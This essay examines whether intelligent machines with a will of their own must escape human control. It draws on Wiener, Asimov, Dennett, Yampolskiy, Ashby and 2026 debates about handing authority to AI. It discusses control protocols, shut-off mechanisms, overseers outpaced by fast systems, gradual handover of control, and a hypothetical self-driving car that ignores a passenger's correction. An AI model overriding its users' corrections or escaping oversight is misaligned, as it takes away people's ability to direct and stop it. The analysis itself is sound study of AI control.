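# Is control over intelligent machines lost once they have a will of their own? Horses, cars and robots compared

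## What is the argument that a machine with a will of its own escapes control?

The belief that an intelligent machine must escape human control is an old theme of fiction and philosophy, and it recurs in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). According to the argument, a hammer does only what its user makes it do because it has no aims, but a machine with intelligence, autonomy or free will would pursue its own aims, and its owner could not hold it back. People often make the argument by comparing robots with horses and cars. An owner can tame a horse, which has a will, and a driver can steer a car, which has none, but a thinking robot would have both a machine's power and a will that nobody could tame.

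*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) entirely rejects the popular assumption that nothing can come out of a machine except what its makers put in, so that it must always remain subject to them. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He wrote that this assumption had led many people to laugh off the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind. Wiener pointed out that machines, which had only power in Butler's day, could by 1960 also do some thinking and communicating.

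### The premises, and the horse, the car and the robot

Set out in steps, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A tool is controllable because it has no aims.
2. Intelligence or autonomy gives a machine aims of its own.
3. A thing with aims of its own follows them instead of its owner's.
4. A horse has aims of its own, but people can tame it because its mind is weaker than theirs. The mind of an intelligent machine would not be weaker, so people could not tame it.

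Therefore people lose control of an intelligent machine.

The car illustrates premise 1. It is far stronger than its driver and can easily kill him, yet it goes where he steers, which suggests that power alone does not threaten control. The horse is an exception to premise 3. It is also stronger than its rider and wants grass, company and distance from whatever frightens it, yet people ride it. Premise 4 attributes this exception to the horse's weak mind. The robot then lacks both safeguards, since it has aims, unlike the car, and a strong mind, unlike the horse.

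The argument therefore depends heavily on the word "because" in premises 1 and 4. Perhaps a car is controllable because engineers gave it a steering wheel and brakes. Perhaps a horse is manageable because of its training or breeding, or because it wants little besides food and shelter. The argument usually mentions only taming, which accustoms one animal to people and their commands during its life. Domestication, by contrast, changes a population's inherited temperament and body through breeding over generations. If the horse's docility owes more to its training, breeding or modest wants than to a weak mind, the argument leaves open whether a robot with a will of its own would escape control.

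The argument also has a logical gap. Even if everything without aims is controllable, it does not follow that things with aims are uncontrollable, just as "all fish can swim" does not imply that other animals cannot. Only premise 3 fills this gap, and it relies on the words "instead of". But an agent's aims may coincide with its owner's, or conflict with them only occasionally, and in those cases following its own aims does the owner little or no harm.

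The comparison with animals can also support the opposite conclusion. Darling, who writes on the ethics of robots, urges people to drop the "Frankenstein complex" about a robot takeover and think of robots as partners, much as they think of domestic animals.

### Acting alone, wanting something else and choosing freely

The argument depends more than it appears to on words such as "will" and "autonomy", so its terms need defining. Control is the ability to bring a thing into whichever of its possible states one wants, so a driver controls a car even though he cannot make it fly. Control is lost when people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. A tool serves a goal only when someone uses it, while an agent chooses actions to pursue goals.

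Autonomy means operating without moment-to-moment human direction, as a thermostat does. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (Elkus, 2019) points out that someone sets the temperature once and the device maintains it by negative feedback, counteracting any departure from the set point. No one thinks the thermostat would prefer another temperature.

A thing has a will of its own, free or not, when its goals can differ from those of its owner or user. A horse that turns for the stable while its rider wants to go on has a will in this sense. Having such a will has little to do with supervision, since a horse on a short lead, closely watched by its owner, still wants the grass at the side of the road.

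Free will is the further capacity to choose between real alternatives in a way that makes the choice one's own. Philosophers dispute what this requires. Compatibilists, for instance, hold that free will can exist even if prior causes settle every choice. A rider has trouble controlling a bolting horse whichever side is right.

Premise 2 treats one of these conditions, autonomy, as a source of another, having aims of its own. Many machines can plausibly be called autonomous, but the conclusion requires machines with aims of their own. An engineer who leaves a machine running overnight gives it autonomy, but doing so does not give it any goal beyond the one he set.

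Wiener's own example, programs that play checkers (draughts), does not involve that extra step. The simplest programs scored each possible move using fixed weights for such things as pieces gained or lost and the mobility of the pieces, then played the highest-scoring move. An opponent could learn how these programs played and exploit it. The learning programs periodically reviewed the record of earlier games, worked out which weights had gone with winning, and used those weights in later games. After 10 to 20 hours of this, they played markedly better than the person who had programmed them. Wiener wrote that such machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their maker.

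The programmer could no longer foresee the program's moves or beat it at checkers. He could still switch it off, and it still played to win, as he had intended. In the terms defined above, it had autonomy and more skill than its maker, but no will of its own. The example supports only the careful claim that his control was no longer "completely effective."

Wiener returned to the puzzle in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a book on cybernetics and religion, where he asked whether a creator can play a real game against his own creature and lose. According to Elkus, he can, provided that the legal moves are knowable, an unambiguous measure ranks moves as better or worse, and the creature can adjust its play to score higher on that measure. This adjustment can be mechanical, so the creature doesn't need anything like a human mind. A designer can therefore lose to his machine at a task he set it, but this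 doesn't mean he has lost the power to stop it.

### Better machines and less control

A long view of technology also supports Premise 2. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov took that view in his essay "The Machine and the Robot". Author Wars' bibliographic entry for the essay dates it to 1978 and lists it in the anthology *Science Fiction: Contemporary Mythology*. It is also cited under 1981.

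Asimov starts from the physicist's definition of a machine as a device that carries a force from the point where someone applies it to the point where it does its work, changing its strength and direction. By that definition a sharpened stone is a machine. The stone hardly leaves the hand, whereas a spear has some independence once it is thrown. Asimov argues that all later development has gone in the same direction. People always improve their machines, making them less controlled by humans and more self-controlled, at a growing pace, until the machines have a kind of will of their own.

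Asimov writes that as human control decreases, "the machine becomes frightening in exact proportion". People feel that fear in advance because anyone can imagine a day when control is lost completely. He finds early examples of such imagining in Greek myth. The god Hephaestus has golden mechanical women to help him in his palace, and Talos, a bronze warrior made by Daedalus, patrols the shores of Crete until Medea removes the plug in his heel and his vital fluid runs out.

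Asimov mentions the horse only as something to ride. The rider uses reins and spurs to direct muscles stronger than his own, and the horse comes between walking and the sailing ship in a series of examples of how people came to travel on power other than their own. He doesn't discuss plough oxen or cart horses, or contrast tameable animals with untameable machines. Later he writes that the car pollutes the air and, by his figure, kills fifty thousand Americans a year, but he doubts that Americans would ever give it up. He uses the car as his model of a danger that people accept, whereas the popular argument uses it as an example of an obedient machine.

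The spear shows that Asimov conflates directing a machine from moment to moment with being able to correct it. A thrown spear has very little autonomy, since it falls where the throw sends it, but the thrower cannot correct it at all. A space probe has much more autonomy, yet Asimov notes in another essay in the same collection that engineers can send instructions to craft beyond the distant planets and the craft will carry them out. From spear to probe, people have come to direct the machine less from moment to moment but are more able to correct it. The history of machines supports the first half of Asimov's rule much better than it supports a general loss of control.

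Kevin Kelly, an editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, described the same trend in biological terms in his book *Out of Control* (1994). In a passage that Elon University keeps in its records of predictions, he foresaw "machines that become alive, smart, and evolve". Kelly argues that building such machines means losing control of them. The reason is that a maker who wants a machine to adapt to its surroundings, including ones he has never thought of, cannot specify each of its actions beforehand.

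Kelly illustrates the argument with Mickey Mouse. Walt Disney had full control of Mickey in *Steamboat Willie*. An animated character with lifelike behaviour of its own would match its creators' intentions less closely and might turn up on the set in a bad mood. Kelly adds that this will not surprise anyone with children or pets, and that neither children nor pets are completely out of control.

In a passage reprinted by the website Next Nature, Kelly also counts milk cows and carrots as human inventions, as much as steam engines and gunpowder. A milk cow is as lifelike as an invention can be, yet farmers have not lost control of cows. The maker of a lifelike thing gives up the power to specify each of its acts, but the example of the cow suggests that he need not give up the power to direct, correct and stop it.

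### Intelligence against obedience

Wiener again gives the strongest short case for premises 3 and 4. He draws it from slavery, which he calls self-contradictory as well as cruel. A slaveholder wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to help with his tasks and subservient. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," Wiener writes. He supposes that in the ancient world a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a duller Roman master, and he expects machines to come closer to such dominance as they work at a higher psychological level.

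The difficulty is real, because no order covers every case. A useful servant has to fill the gaps with his own judgement, and someone who can judge how to carry out an order can also judge the order. But the passage offers little evidence. Wiener names no slave or master and is guessing at what must have happened. The word "complete" also limits his claim, because it allows for a servant who is very intelligent and mostly compliant.

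The analogy also has a more serious weakness. The Greek philosopher wanted freedom because he had a life and wants independent of his master, and his intelligence helped him act on them. Wiener's comparison therefore gives good support to the claim that a clever being with contrary aims is hard to control. But it gives no reason to accept premise 2, that cleverness brings contrary aims with it, so that premise needs a separate argument.

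John C. Wright, a science-fiction writer and a severe critic of Asimov, tries to argue that a machine with a will of its own escapes control in *I, Robot*, an essay that shares its title with Asimov's story collection. He attacks the Three Laws of Robotics, the built-in rules by which Asimov's fictional robots put human safety first, obedience second and their own survival third. Wright objects that ranking these things means making moral judgements, which are always about risks of good and harm. He argues that a self-aware machine able to make such judgements would be a creature and no longer a tool. In his view it would share the failings of human nature, because if people could make perfect beings, they would long ago have raised perfect children. He concludes that a manlike machine could not be harmless.

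Wright also argues that "no one can obey an order he cannot disobey". Shuffling a pack of cards puts them in a certain arrangement, but nobody would call that obedience, because the cards decide nothing. If a chip made a robot obey, the robot might read its own schematics and take the chip out. A second chip might prevent it from wanting to, but Wright answers that a robot that would never object to the chip does not need one.

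Part of this argument is true only by definition, because Wright includes human sinfulness in the meaning of "manlike". A machine could perhaps weigh harms without greed or resentment. His point about obedience is harder to dismiss. He grants that a trained animal obeys, because it has learned to connect a sign with an act. If only a being that could disobey can obey, then obedience requires a will, and premise 3, that a thing with its own aims simply follows them, cannot be right. Wright does not draw this conclusion. His remaining claim is that the maker of such a creature could never be certain that it would obey. A horse's owner cannot be certain of that either, yet most people would still say that he controls his horse.

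### Two failures in the old stories

Asimov says that stories about intelligent machines have only one basic plot, in which the machine "is created to serve man" but "ends by dominating man". His examples are the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", the Golem and Frankenstein's creature, though these three stories describe different dangers.

In Goethe's ballad "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to carry water while his master is away. When he cannot make it stop, he splits it with a hatchet, but both halves keep carrying water until the master comes home and ends the spell. The Golem of Prague, a clay servant that legend credits to Rabbi Loew, also runs amok until someone brings it back under control. Neither the broom nor the Golem wants anything. The broom keeps doing what the boy told it to do, and the house floods because he does not know the word that would stop it.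 The master can control the same broom because he knows the word.

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), by contrast, the creature has wants of its own. It makes demands on its maker and turns on him after he spurns it. Frankenstein could not regain control by remembering a forgotten word. The robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which introduced the word "robot", also rebel against their makers, whom they wipe out.

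| Story | What the creation is after | Why its maker cannot stop it | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sorcerer's apprentice | Nothing beyond the order | He does not know the command | A known command to stop |
| *Frankenstein* | Its own wants | It resists him | Better treatment, different wants, or superior force |

The four-premise argument applies only to creatures like Frankenstein's. Although Wiener talked of slaves, he worried at least as much about machines like the broom, because of their speed. He observes that by the time a driver has processed what he senses and stopped the car, it may already have hit a wall. People are always in that position with a machine that processes data faster than they can follow, and they may not know when to turn it off until it is too late.

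Wiener compares this to ataxia, an illness in which a patient's muscles may be healthy but he cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are. Similarly, a person may have a working switch but lack the information he needs to know that he should use it. Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It can bankrupt its owner by making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Nothing in the factory has a will, and the example does not rely on premises 2 to 4.

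Asimov's account of the deepest human fear suggests that intelligent machines could also escape control by replacing humanity, as children replace their parents. He argues that people have rarely abandoned a technology merely because it was dangerous. They added chimneys against smoke, shields against spears and city walls against armies. Even the atomic bomb, which many people wanted to give up as soon as they saw it, is still here. What people dread most is irreversible change, above all ageing and death, and with death the knowledge that younger people will take their place.

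Machines could escape control without revolting. Asimov describes people handing more and more of their affairs to computers and accepting the answers with growing humility. If people went on until they could no longer direct or correct the result, they would have lost control to machines that had never refused an order. Asimov did not think that fighting the machines would help, or that the outcome would necessarily be bad. In the Greek myth he uses as his model, Cronus swallows his children so that none can replace him, but Zeus replaces him anyway and, in Asimov's opinion, rules better.

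## What does it mean to control something that acts on its own?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defined control in *Elbow Room* (1984), his book on free will. A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. A hobbyist controls a model plane by radio if he can make it climb, bank or land when he likes. If the rudder sticks and the plane can only turn right, he controls it less.

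On Dennett's definition, B can have wants and still be controlled. A shepherd who can send her sheepdog left, right or home controls the dog, although the dog has many wants of its own. The definition therefore conflicts with the old argument, which treats having aims and being under control as opposites.

Control is also different from causation. Dennett (2019) used the contrast between remote control and ballistic trajectories to show this, and Asimov's space probe and thrown spear differ in the same way. The engine and the wind cause most of what the hobbyist's remote-controlled plane does, yet he can correct it at any moment. Winning, in *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control*, cites a related test from the information theorist Donald MacKay: a controlling input determines the form of an output without supplying all its energy. A rider's light pull on the reins meets this test.

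*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, with no mention of a controlled thing. In its example, a farmer has a great harvest but stays hungry because he cannot cook. He may have perfect control of his plough but not of whether he eats. This definition suits questions about whether people still get what they need once many machines are at work, while Dennett's suits questions about a particular machine.

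### Steering, setting goals, stopping and shaping

There are at least four ways to control something that acts on its own. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner can steer each movement with a remote control. She can set it a goal, such as cleaning the kitchen, and leave the route to the machine. She can stop it with a button. Its manufacturer shaped its dispositions beforehand by programming it to turn back at the top of a staircase.

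When a machine acts on its own, its owner gives up only steering it. If the owner of a cleaning robot goes out for the afternoon, it still cleans the kitchen she chose and avoids the stairs. She may be unable to stop it while she is out, but that is because she can't reach the button. A phone app would solve this without making the robot less autonomous.

Setting goals gives more control over a thermostat than over an employee. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024) describes control by its target, a point or region among a system's possible states, and by whether the aim is to reach or avoid that target. In a control system such as a thermostat, a designer or a process of selection has fixed the goal. Agents, by contrast, can supposedly generate their own goals to varying degrees, so an employer can set only some of an employee's goals.

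Even an obedient agent may choose surprising means. Winning calls a controller closed-ended if it has a fixed relation between input and output, and open-ended if one can rely on it to select whatever response is appropriate. A thermostat is closed-ended, while a chauffeur asked to reach the airport by six is open-ended, because he picks the route and changes it if there is a traffic jam. The passenger controls the destination but may not like how fast the chauffeur takes corners.

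Stopping a machine is a crude form of control because it can put the machine into only one state. By Dennett's definition, someone who can only stop a machine has little control over it. But when steering, goals and design have all failed, people need the ability to stop it more than anything else. Some machines are also dangerous to stop, such as an aircraft in flight or a pacemaker.

Shaping an agent's dispositions is an indirect way to control it. On the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, tsvibt (2022) calls it transmission when X controls Z by controlling how Y controls Z. For example, a dog trainer controls what a dog does in the park next month by controlling the habits it forms now. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) applies a similar idea to AI. He distinguishes capability control, which uses closed environments, shut-off mechanisms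 and tripwires to limit what a system can do, from motivational control, which designs the system not to want to cause harm. He regards capability control as temporary at best, and thinks designers probably have to build in motivational control before they release a system.

Although the shaper is usually absent when a mistake appears, shaping has the advantage of acting on the aims themselves. Premise 3 of the old argument, that a thing with aims of its own follows them instead of its owner's, assumes that the owner had no part in forming those aims. Dog trainers and engineers do help form them, but they do not always get the aims they intended.

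### A passenger asks the car to stop

Yampolskiy illustrates four kinds of control with a passenger in a self-driving car who says, "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does | What decides the stopping place |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | The literal command |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder | The command and common sense |
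| Aligned | Pulls in at the first rest stop, because the passenger probably wants a restroom | A guess about the reason for the command |
| Delegated | Stops at a gym without any command, because a workout would do the passenger good | The car's judgement of what is good for the passenger |

All four cars are equally autonomous as drivers, since the passenger steers none of them, but they differ in how much of the goal she supplies. Explicit control gives her exactly what she said, which is unlikely to be what she wanted if a lorry is close behind. Aligned control serves her better if the car correctly guesses why she asked. But she may have asked because she felt sick or saw someone lying hurt at the roadside, and then the implicit car would serve her better.

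Her control therefore depends heavily on how the car responds when she corrects it. If she says "No, here" and the aligned car pulls over, she has lost only a few seconds. But if it drives on to the rest stop because it still predicts that she wants a restroom, she has lost control of where it stops, even if its designers meant well.

Delegated control is an odd member of the list, because Yampolskiy himself says that the AI is in control in that case. He argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI and that they must choose between control and safety. People in charge may give contradictory or malevolent orders, while a machine in charge leaves them subject to its decisions. The choice is less stark when a passenger asks the car to stop, because a car under implicit control obeys her and keeps her safe, though it takes slightly longer to stop.

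### Three responses to twelve disturbances

A person's controls may all work and still be too few. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, called this limit the law of requisite variety in his textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). By variety he meant the number of distinct possibilities. The law applies to any regulator, meaning a person or device that acts to keep something in a desired condition despite disturbances.

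Suppose that 12 kinds of disturbance can occur and the regulator has 3 responses. Ashby assumed that each response gives different outcomes for different disturbances. With 3 responses for 12 disturbances, the regulator must use at least one response for 4 or more disturbances, so at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different outcomes remain. Six responses would lower the minimum to 2, and the regulator would need 12 to have any chance of always producing the same outcome.

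An entry in an online encyclopedia of cybernetics, *The Law of Requisite Variety*, writes the rule with logarithms, which turn the division into subtraction, and adds a term for passive buffering:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(E) is the variety of the outcomes, V(D) of the disturbances and V(R) of the responses, while K is the variety that buffering absorbs before the regulator acts. Thick walls, for example, even out the temperature of a house before the heating comes on. In bits (logarithms to base 2), 12 disturbances have a variety of about 3.58 and 3 responses about 1.58, which leaves 2 bits, or 4 outcomes. One bit of buffering would reduce this to 2 outcomes.

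When a person oversees a versatile system, the disturbances she has to counter are the system's own actions. If it can go wrong in 12 ways and she can only approve, reject or send back its work, she may be unable to guarantee the one result she wants. The problem is worse when the system acts much faster than she does. Chin and colleagues count how often a controller can intervene as part of its variety. If she makes one decision a minute and the system acts 100 times a second, she makes one decision for every 6,000 actions.

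However, Ashby's assumption often fails in the overseer's favour, because one response can give the same outcome for many disturbances. A driver's brake stops the car whether a child, a dog or a fallen branch is in the road, and an off switch works in the same way. The law therefore restricts steering and detailed correction far more than stopping, provided that "off" is an acceptable outcome and the switch still works. An overseer can also reduce the number of disturbances by giving the machine fewer tools, or add responses by using other machines as monitors, though she then has to keep control of the monitors too.

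A machine can also cause some people to lose control while it remains under the control of others. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and journals swamped with fake submissions. An editor with three reviewers and ten thousand submissions has lost control of her journal's standards, even though the programs that wrote the submissions did what their users asked.

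### Can control and automation both be high?

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman claims in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that human control and automation are two separate dimensions, so a well-designed product can have a lot of both. He rejects the idea of a single scale from full human control to full automation, which people often imagine and which the levels of driving automation encourage. A bicycle offers much control and little automation, and an airbag the reverse. A digital camera offers much of both, since it sets the focus and exposure while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment and can override the settings.

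The camera combines human control with automation because it and the photographer mostly decide different things. When a person and a machine have to decide the same thing at the same time, more control for one means less for the other. An airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second, so giving the driver time to veto it would make it useless. In the Boeing 737 MAX, software automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Faulty readings triggered this software before two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The pilots were trying to raise the nose while the software lowered it, so the more control the software had, the less they had. Shneiderman reasonably treats the aircraft as a warning against excessive automation, but it also shows that human control and automation aren't always independent.

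One of his own examples, the pump that gives hospital patients pain relief, is more complicated. The patient presses a button when she wants a dose, and the pump won't give another until a set time has passed. Her control and the level of automation both seem high, because she controls the timing and the pump prevents an overdose. But the doctors who set the limit have some of the control over the total dose that she would have with an unrestricted supply.

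Chin and colleagues insist that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, and Shneiderman's claim needs the same qualification. Automation can take a particular decision away from one person while leaving people as a whole with at least as much control as before.

### Meaningful human control

Control can also be present in form and absent in substance. In debates about autonomous weapons, governments and campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", because a soldier who presses a button whenever a screen tells him to adds very little. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact sense in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

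- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, and must appreciate that others can rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

A landmine fails the tracking condition because it explodes under whoever steps on it, while the army may have reasons to stop enemy soldiers but has none to kill a child. The officer who ordered it laid may still satisfy the tracing condition, since he knows what mines do and that he is responsible for this one. Conversely, a bank's lending software might respond to all the right considerations but fail the tracing condition because nobody at the bank understands it.

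Neither condition requires anyone to steer the system. A system could meet both while running for days without instructions, and the soldier with the button might fail both even though he approves every strike. The account is therefore well suited to things that act on their own, but it leaves open whose reasons should count. For example, a car that will not exceed the speed limit tracks the legislature's reasons but not those of a driver who wants to go faster.

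Tracking is also hard to verify, much harder than a stop button. A system that met the condition fully would stop whenever its operators had good moral reason to stop it. They could be sure of this only if they knew how it would behave in situations that have not yet arisen.

### Is more control always better?

Sven Nyholm's philosophy paper *A New Control Problem?* (2022) questions the assumption, made in most writing on the subject, that people should want as much control over machines as they can get. Nyholm points out that self-control is usually a virtue, while controlling another person is usually wrong, with slavery as the extreme case. He argues that the more a robot resembles a human being, the more troubling it is, at least symbolically, to want complete control over it. If an AI system were more like an extension of its user, controlling it might count as self-control. According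 to Chin and colleagues, Vacek replied in 2023 that people should have limited yet considerable control over AI.

Nyholm's symbolic objection is a fairly weak argument against controlling a robot that only looks human, because such a robot has no interests to harm. It would be much stronger against controlling a machine that had a life and wants of its own, like the clever slave in Wiener's comparison. Even then, it would mainly be an argument against total control, since people already restrain others who are about to hurt someone.

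Users can have bad intentions, which is a simpler reason to doubt that more control is always better. A car that will not drive into a crowd gives its driver less control than one that will, but it makes everyone else safer. The old argument is about what "people" control, as if they all wanted the same thing.

### Control taken and control handed over

In stories about rebellious robots, the machine takes control. People can also hand control over, as Asimov imagined them doing with their computers, and then the machine doesn't need a will of its own. Handing over control does not always mean losing it. A driver who lets a friend take the wheel still has control if the friend will give the wheel back.

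The AI industry argued publicly about handing over control in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, expected humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases thought it should. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Supporters of the view pointed to self-driving cars, saying that people should logically drive much less once statistics show the cars to be safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

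Mills linked the view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. She also reported that he said people would in many cases want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task from beginning to end. He said government should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and compared the case for rule by AI with old arguments that autocracy is efficient. But he thought more AI agency was clearly desirable in many cases of driving, drug design and programming, according to *Anthropic CEO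 pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building different products. Axios stood by its report.

His distinction is useful, but its two sides overlap. Software that decides who gets a hospital bed completes a task but also governs the people waiting for one. Amodei's own example of a task that may need limits is the use of AI to build more capable AI, which could advance faster than people can control. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, an agency report in The Straits Times, notes that he did not say where the limit should lie. It adds that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to the company's filing for its stock market flotation. That figure suggests that Anthropic's engineers have given up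 much of the line-by-line steering, but it doesn't show how far they still set the goals, check the results or can stop the work.

CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that Amodei wanted governments, society, companies and individuals to share decisions about how much autonomy AI gets, depending on the use, rather than leave them to any single party. Sharing these decisions guards against one party handing over all control, but many small, sensible handovers could still add up to a large transfer of control that nobody chose.

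Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, describes how that might happen even if the AI always acted in people's best interests. As the AI grew cleverer, people would let it make more decisions, until deciding for themselves seemed illogical because the results were worse. Institutions would come to prefer the machine's decisions and resist human ones, and people would lose the skill of deciding. Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian decides for someone who cannot act in their own interest. He assumes that no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy, and notes that American slaveholders defended slavery by claiming that slaves were happy.

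The comparison with slavery is too strong for most delegation. A patient who lets a surgeon decide how to operate is not a slave, partly because she can refuse the operation or find another surgeon. Krook's account of lost skills is more persuasive because it explains how a voluntary handover could become hard to reverse. A hospital that lets software plan its operating lists can return to a human planner only if someone there still knows how to do the job.

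## Does a machine need free will to get out of control?

A hospital can hand its planning to software that has no will. In the old argument, the machine instead takes control, and popular versions often explain this by saying that nobody can control a machine with free will. Other writers argue that machines have no free will and therefore cannot escape control. Both views assume that free will determines whether control succeeds.

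### Three views of free will

Philosophers argue about free will mostly in connection with determinism, the thesis that the state of the world at one moment and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens afterwards. Libertarians (in a non-political sense) hold that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out, so some choices must stay open until the person makes them. Compatibilists think a choice can be free even if it was determined, as long as it came about in the right way, for instance through the person's own wants and reasoning. Sceptics think nobody has free will. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2026) cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers called themselves compatibilists.

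A libertarian will usually deny that an ordinary computer program has free will, because its code and inputs determine every output. Adding chance would not help. Neven, Read and Rees (2021), in *Do Robots powered by a Quantum Processor have the Freedom to swerve?*, imagine a child who always picks vanilla ice cream. If the flavour is instead decided by rolling a die, her behaviour becomes less predictable, but the choice is no longer hers. They still think that a quantum computer leaves room for choice. With about 100 qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, nobody can predict even the probabilities of its outputs, so nobody can rule out that the machine chose one, though they concede that this does not prove it did.

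Even if such a machine had libertarian freedom, its owner could still cut the power, just as a locked door holds a prisoner whether or not he has free will.

Sceptics about free will have an especially good reason to reject the second inference. They think no one has free will, so they must accept that many convicts and mutinous sailors have escaped control without it.

For a compatibilist, whether a machine has free will depends on how it arrives at its actions. Compatibilists therefore need to specify which way of arriving at them counts as free, and a computer scientist made one of the most exact attempts to do so.

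### "I can, but I won't"

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, treated free will as a feature that engineers would have to design. The motto of his paper *Free will, even for robots* (McCarthy, 2000), "I can, but I won't", comes from a four-year-old, Sarah McCarthy. He thought free will comes in degrees: a car has none, a chess program has a little because it considers alternative moves, and a human being has a lot. Robots as intelligent as people would need almost as much as people have, "even to be useful servants". His view therefore conflicts with the idea that free will makes a machine a bad servant.

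He defined "can" by a thought experiment. Cut the wires that carry a device's signals to the rest of the world, and feed in signals by hand instead. The device can bring about a result if some series of hand-fed signals would bring it about. His worked example has three simple devices, here called A, B and C:

- B stores a number, which starts at 0. At each tick of the clock, B adds A's signal and twice C's signal to it.
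- A sends 2 at the first tick and 1 at every later tick.
- C always sends 0.

B therefore stores 0, then 2, 3, 4 and so on, and never stores 1. A can make B store 1 by sending 1 at the first tick, but it won't. C can't make B store 1, because A's 2 arrives at the first tick whatever C sends, and the total never goes down. There is a real difference between what A won't do and what C can't do, even though the devices are deterministic.

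The definition also separates two ways of controlling a machine. One is to limit what it can do, which depends on its position in the world, such as where its wires lead. The other is to influence what it will do, which depends on its inner workings. A robot's owner can lock the door or train the robot to stay in, and neither requires a theory of free will. East Germany denied its citizens choices but, as McCarthy remarked, it did not deny them the kind of freedom that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics.

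*Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2002) offers a narrower definition of free will. An agent has it only if it works out several possible actions and their consequences, then takes the action whose consequences it prefers. McCarthy allowed readers to call this "imitation free will" if their philosophy required it. A noughts-and-crosses program that compares moves in this way has free will, while one that plays exactly the same moves by looking up each position in a table does not. Opponents would find the two programs equally hard to beat and could switch off either one.

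McCarthy suspected that almost no animals compare consequences. If he was right, a bolting horse has no free will in his sense, yet its rider has still lost control of it.

### List's three conditions and Martela's agents

List looks for free will in how people have to explain a system's behaviour, rather than in its program. He sets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** the system acts towards goals on the basis of beliefs and desires, or of internal states that play the same role.
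- **Alternative possibilities:** it has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control:** those internal states make the difference to what it does. A committee member controls his vote if he raises his arm when he intends to vote yes, would also do so in similar circumstances, and would leave it down without the intention.

A deterministic program seems to fail the second condition, because its exact state allows only one next state. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. "The robot is in the kitchen with a half-full battery and two jobs to do" fits an enormous number of exact electronic states, some of which lead to one job and some to the other. So both actions are possible at the level at which people describe agents. A libertarian will object that the robot is only ever in one of those exact states. List answers that choices belong to agents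 rather than their circuits, just as they belong to people rather than their neurons.

List would not attribute free will to everything that fits the description. He sees no reason to treat a thermostat as an agent, because a mechanical explanation is simpler and works just as well as saying that it "wants" 20 degrees. He says the same about a chess computer, to which McCarthy had granted a little free will. People qualify because nobody can explain elections or shopping without assuming that voters and shoppers choose. A sufficiently complex AI system could qualify for the same reason.

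A problem with this test is that what people can explain depends on how clever they are. McCarthy imagined superhuman Martians who could work out a chess program's next move from its electronics. Such Martians might not need to treat people as agents either. List partly guards against this by treating a useful explanation as evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive. But the evidence is weaker if it reflects the limits of the people giving the explanation.

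*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a different criticism, that List confuses functional autonomy with the freedom that responsibility requires. It draws on the libertarian philosopher Robert Kane, who asked whether an agent is the real origin of its own will. List does separate free will from moral responsibility, and he thinks great apes plausibly have free will but largely lack moral responsibility. That distinction does not answer Kane's question, which is most pressing for a machine whose makers chose its goals.

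In 2024 writers still disagreed about whether language models were agents. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, concluded that they were not yet agents, but thought that a suitable architecture built around them might produce one. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024), by contrast, claimed that the models already fitted a compatibilist definition of free will.

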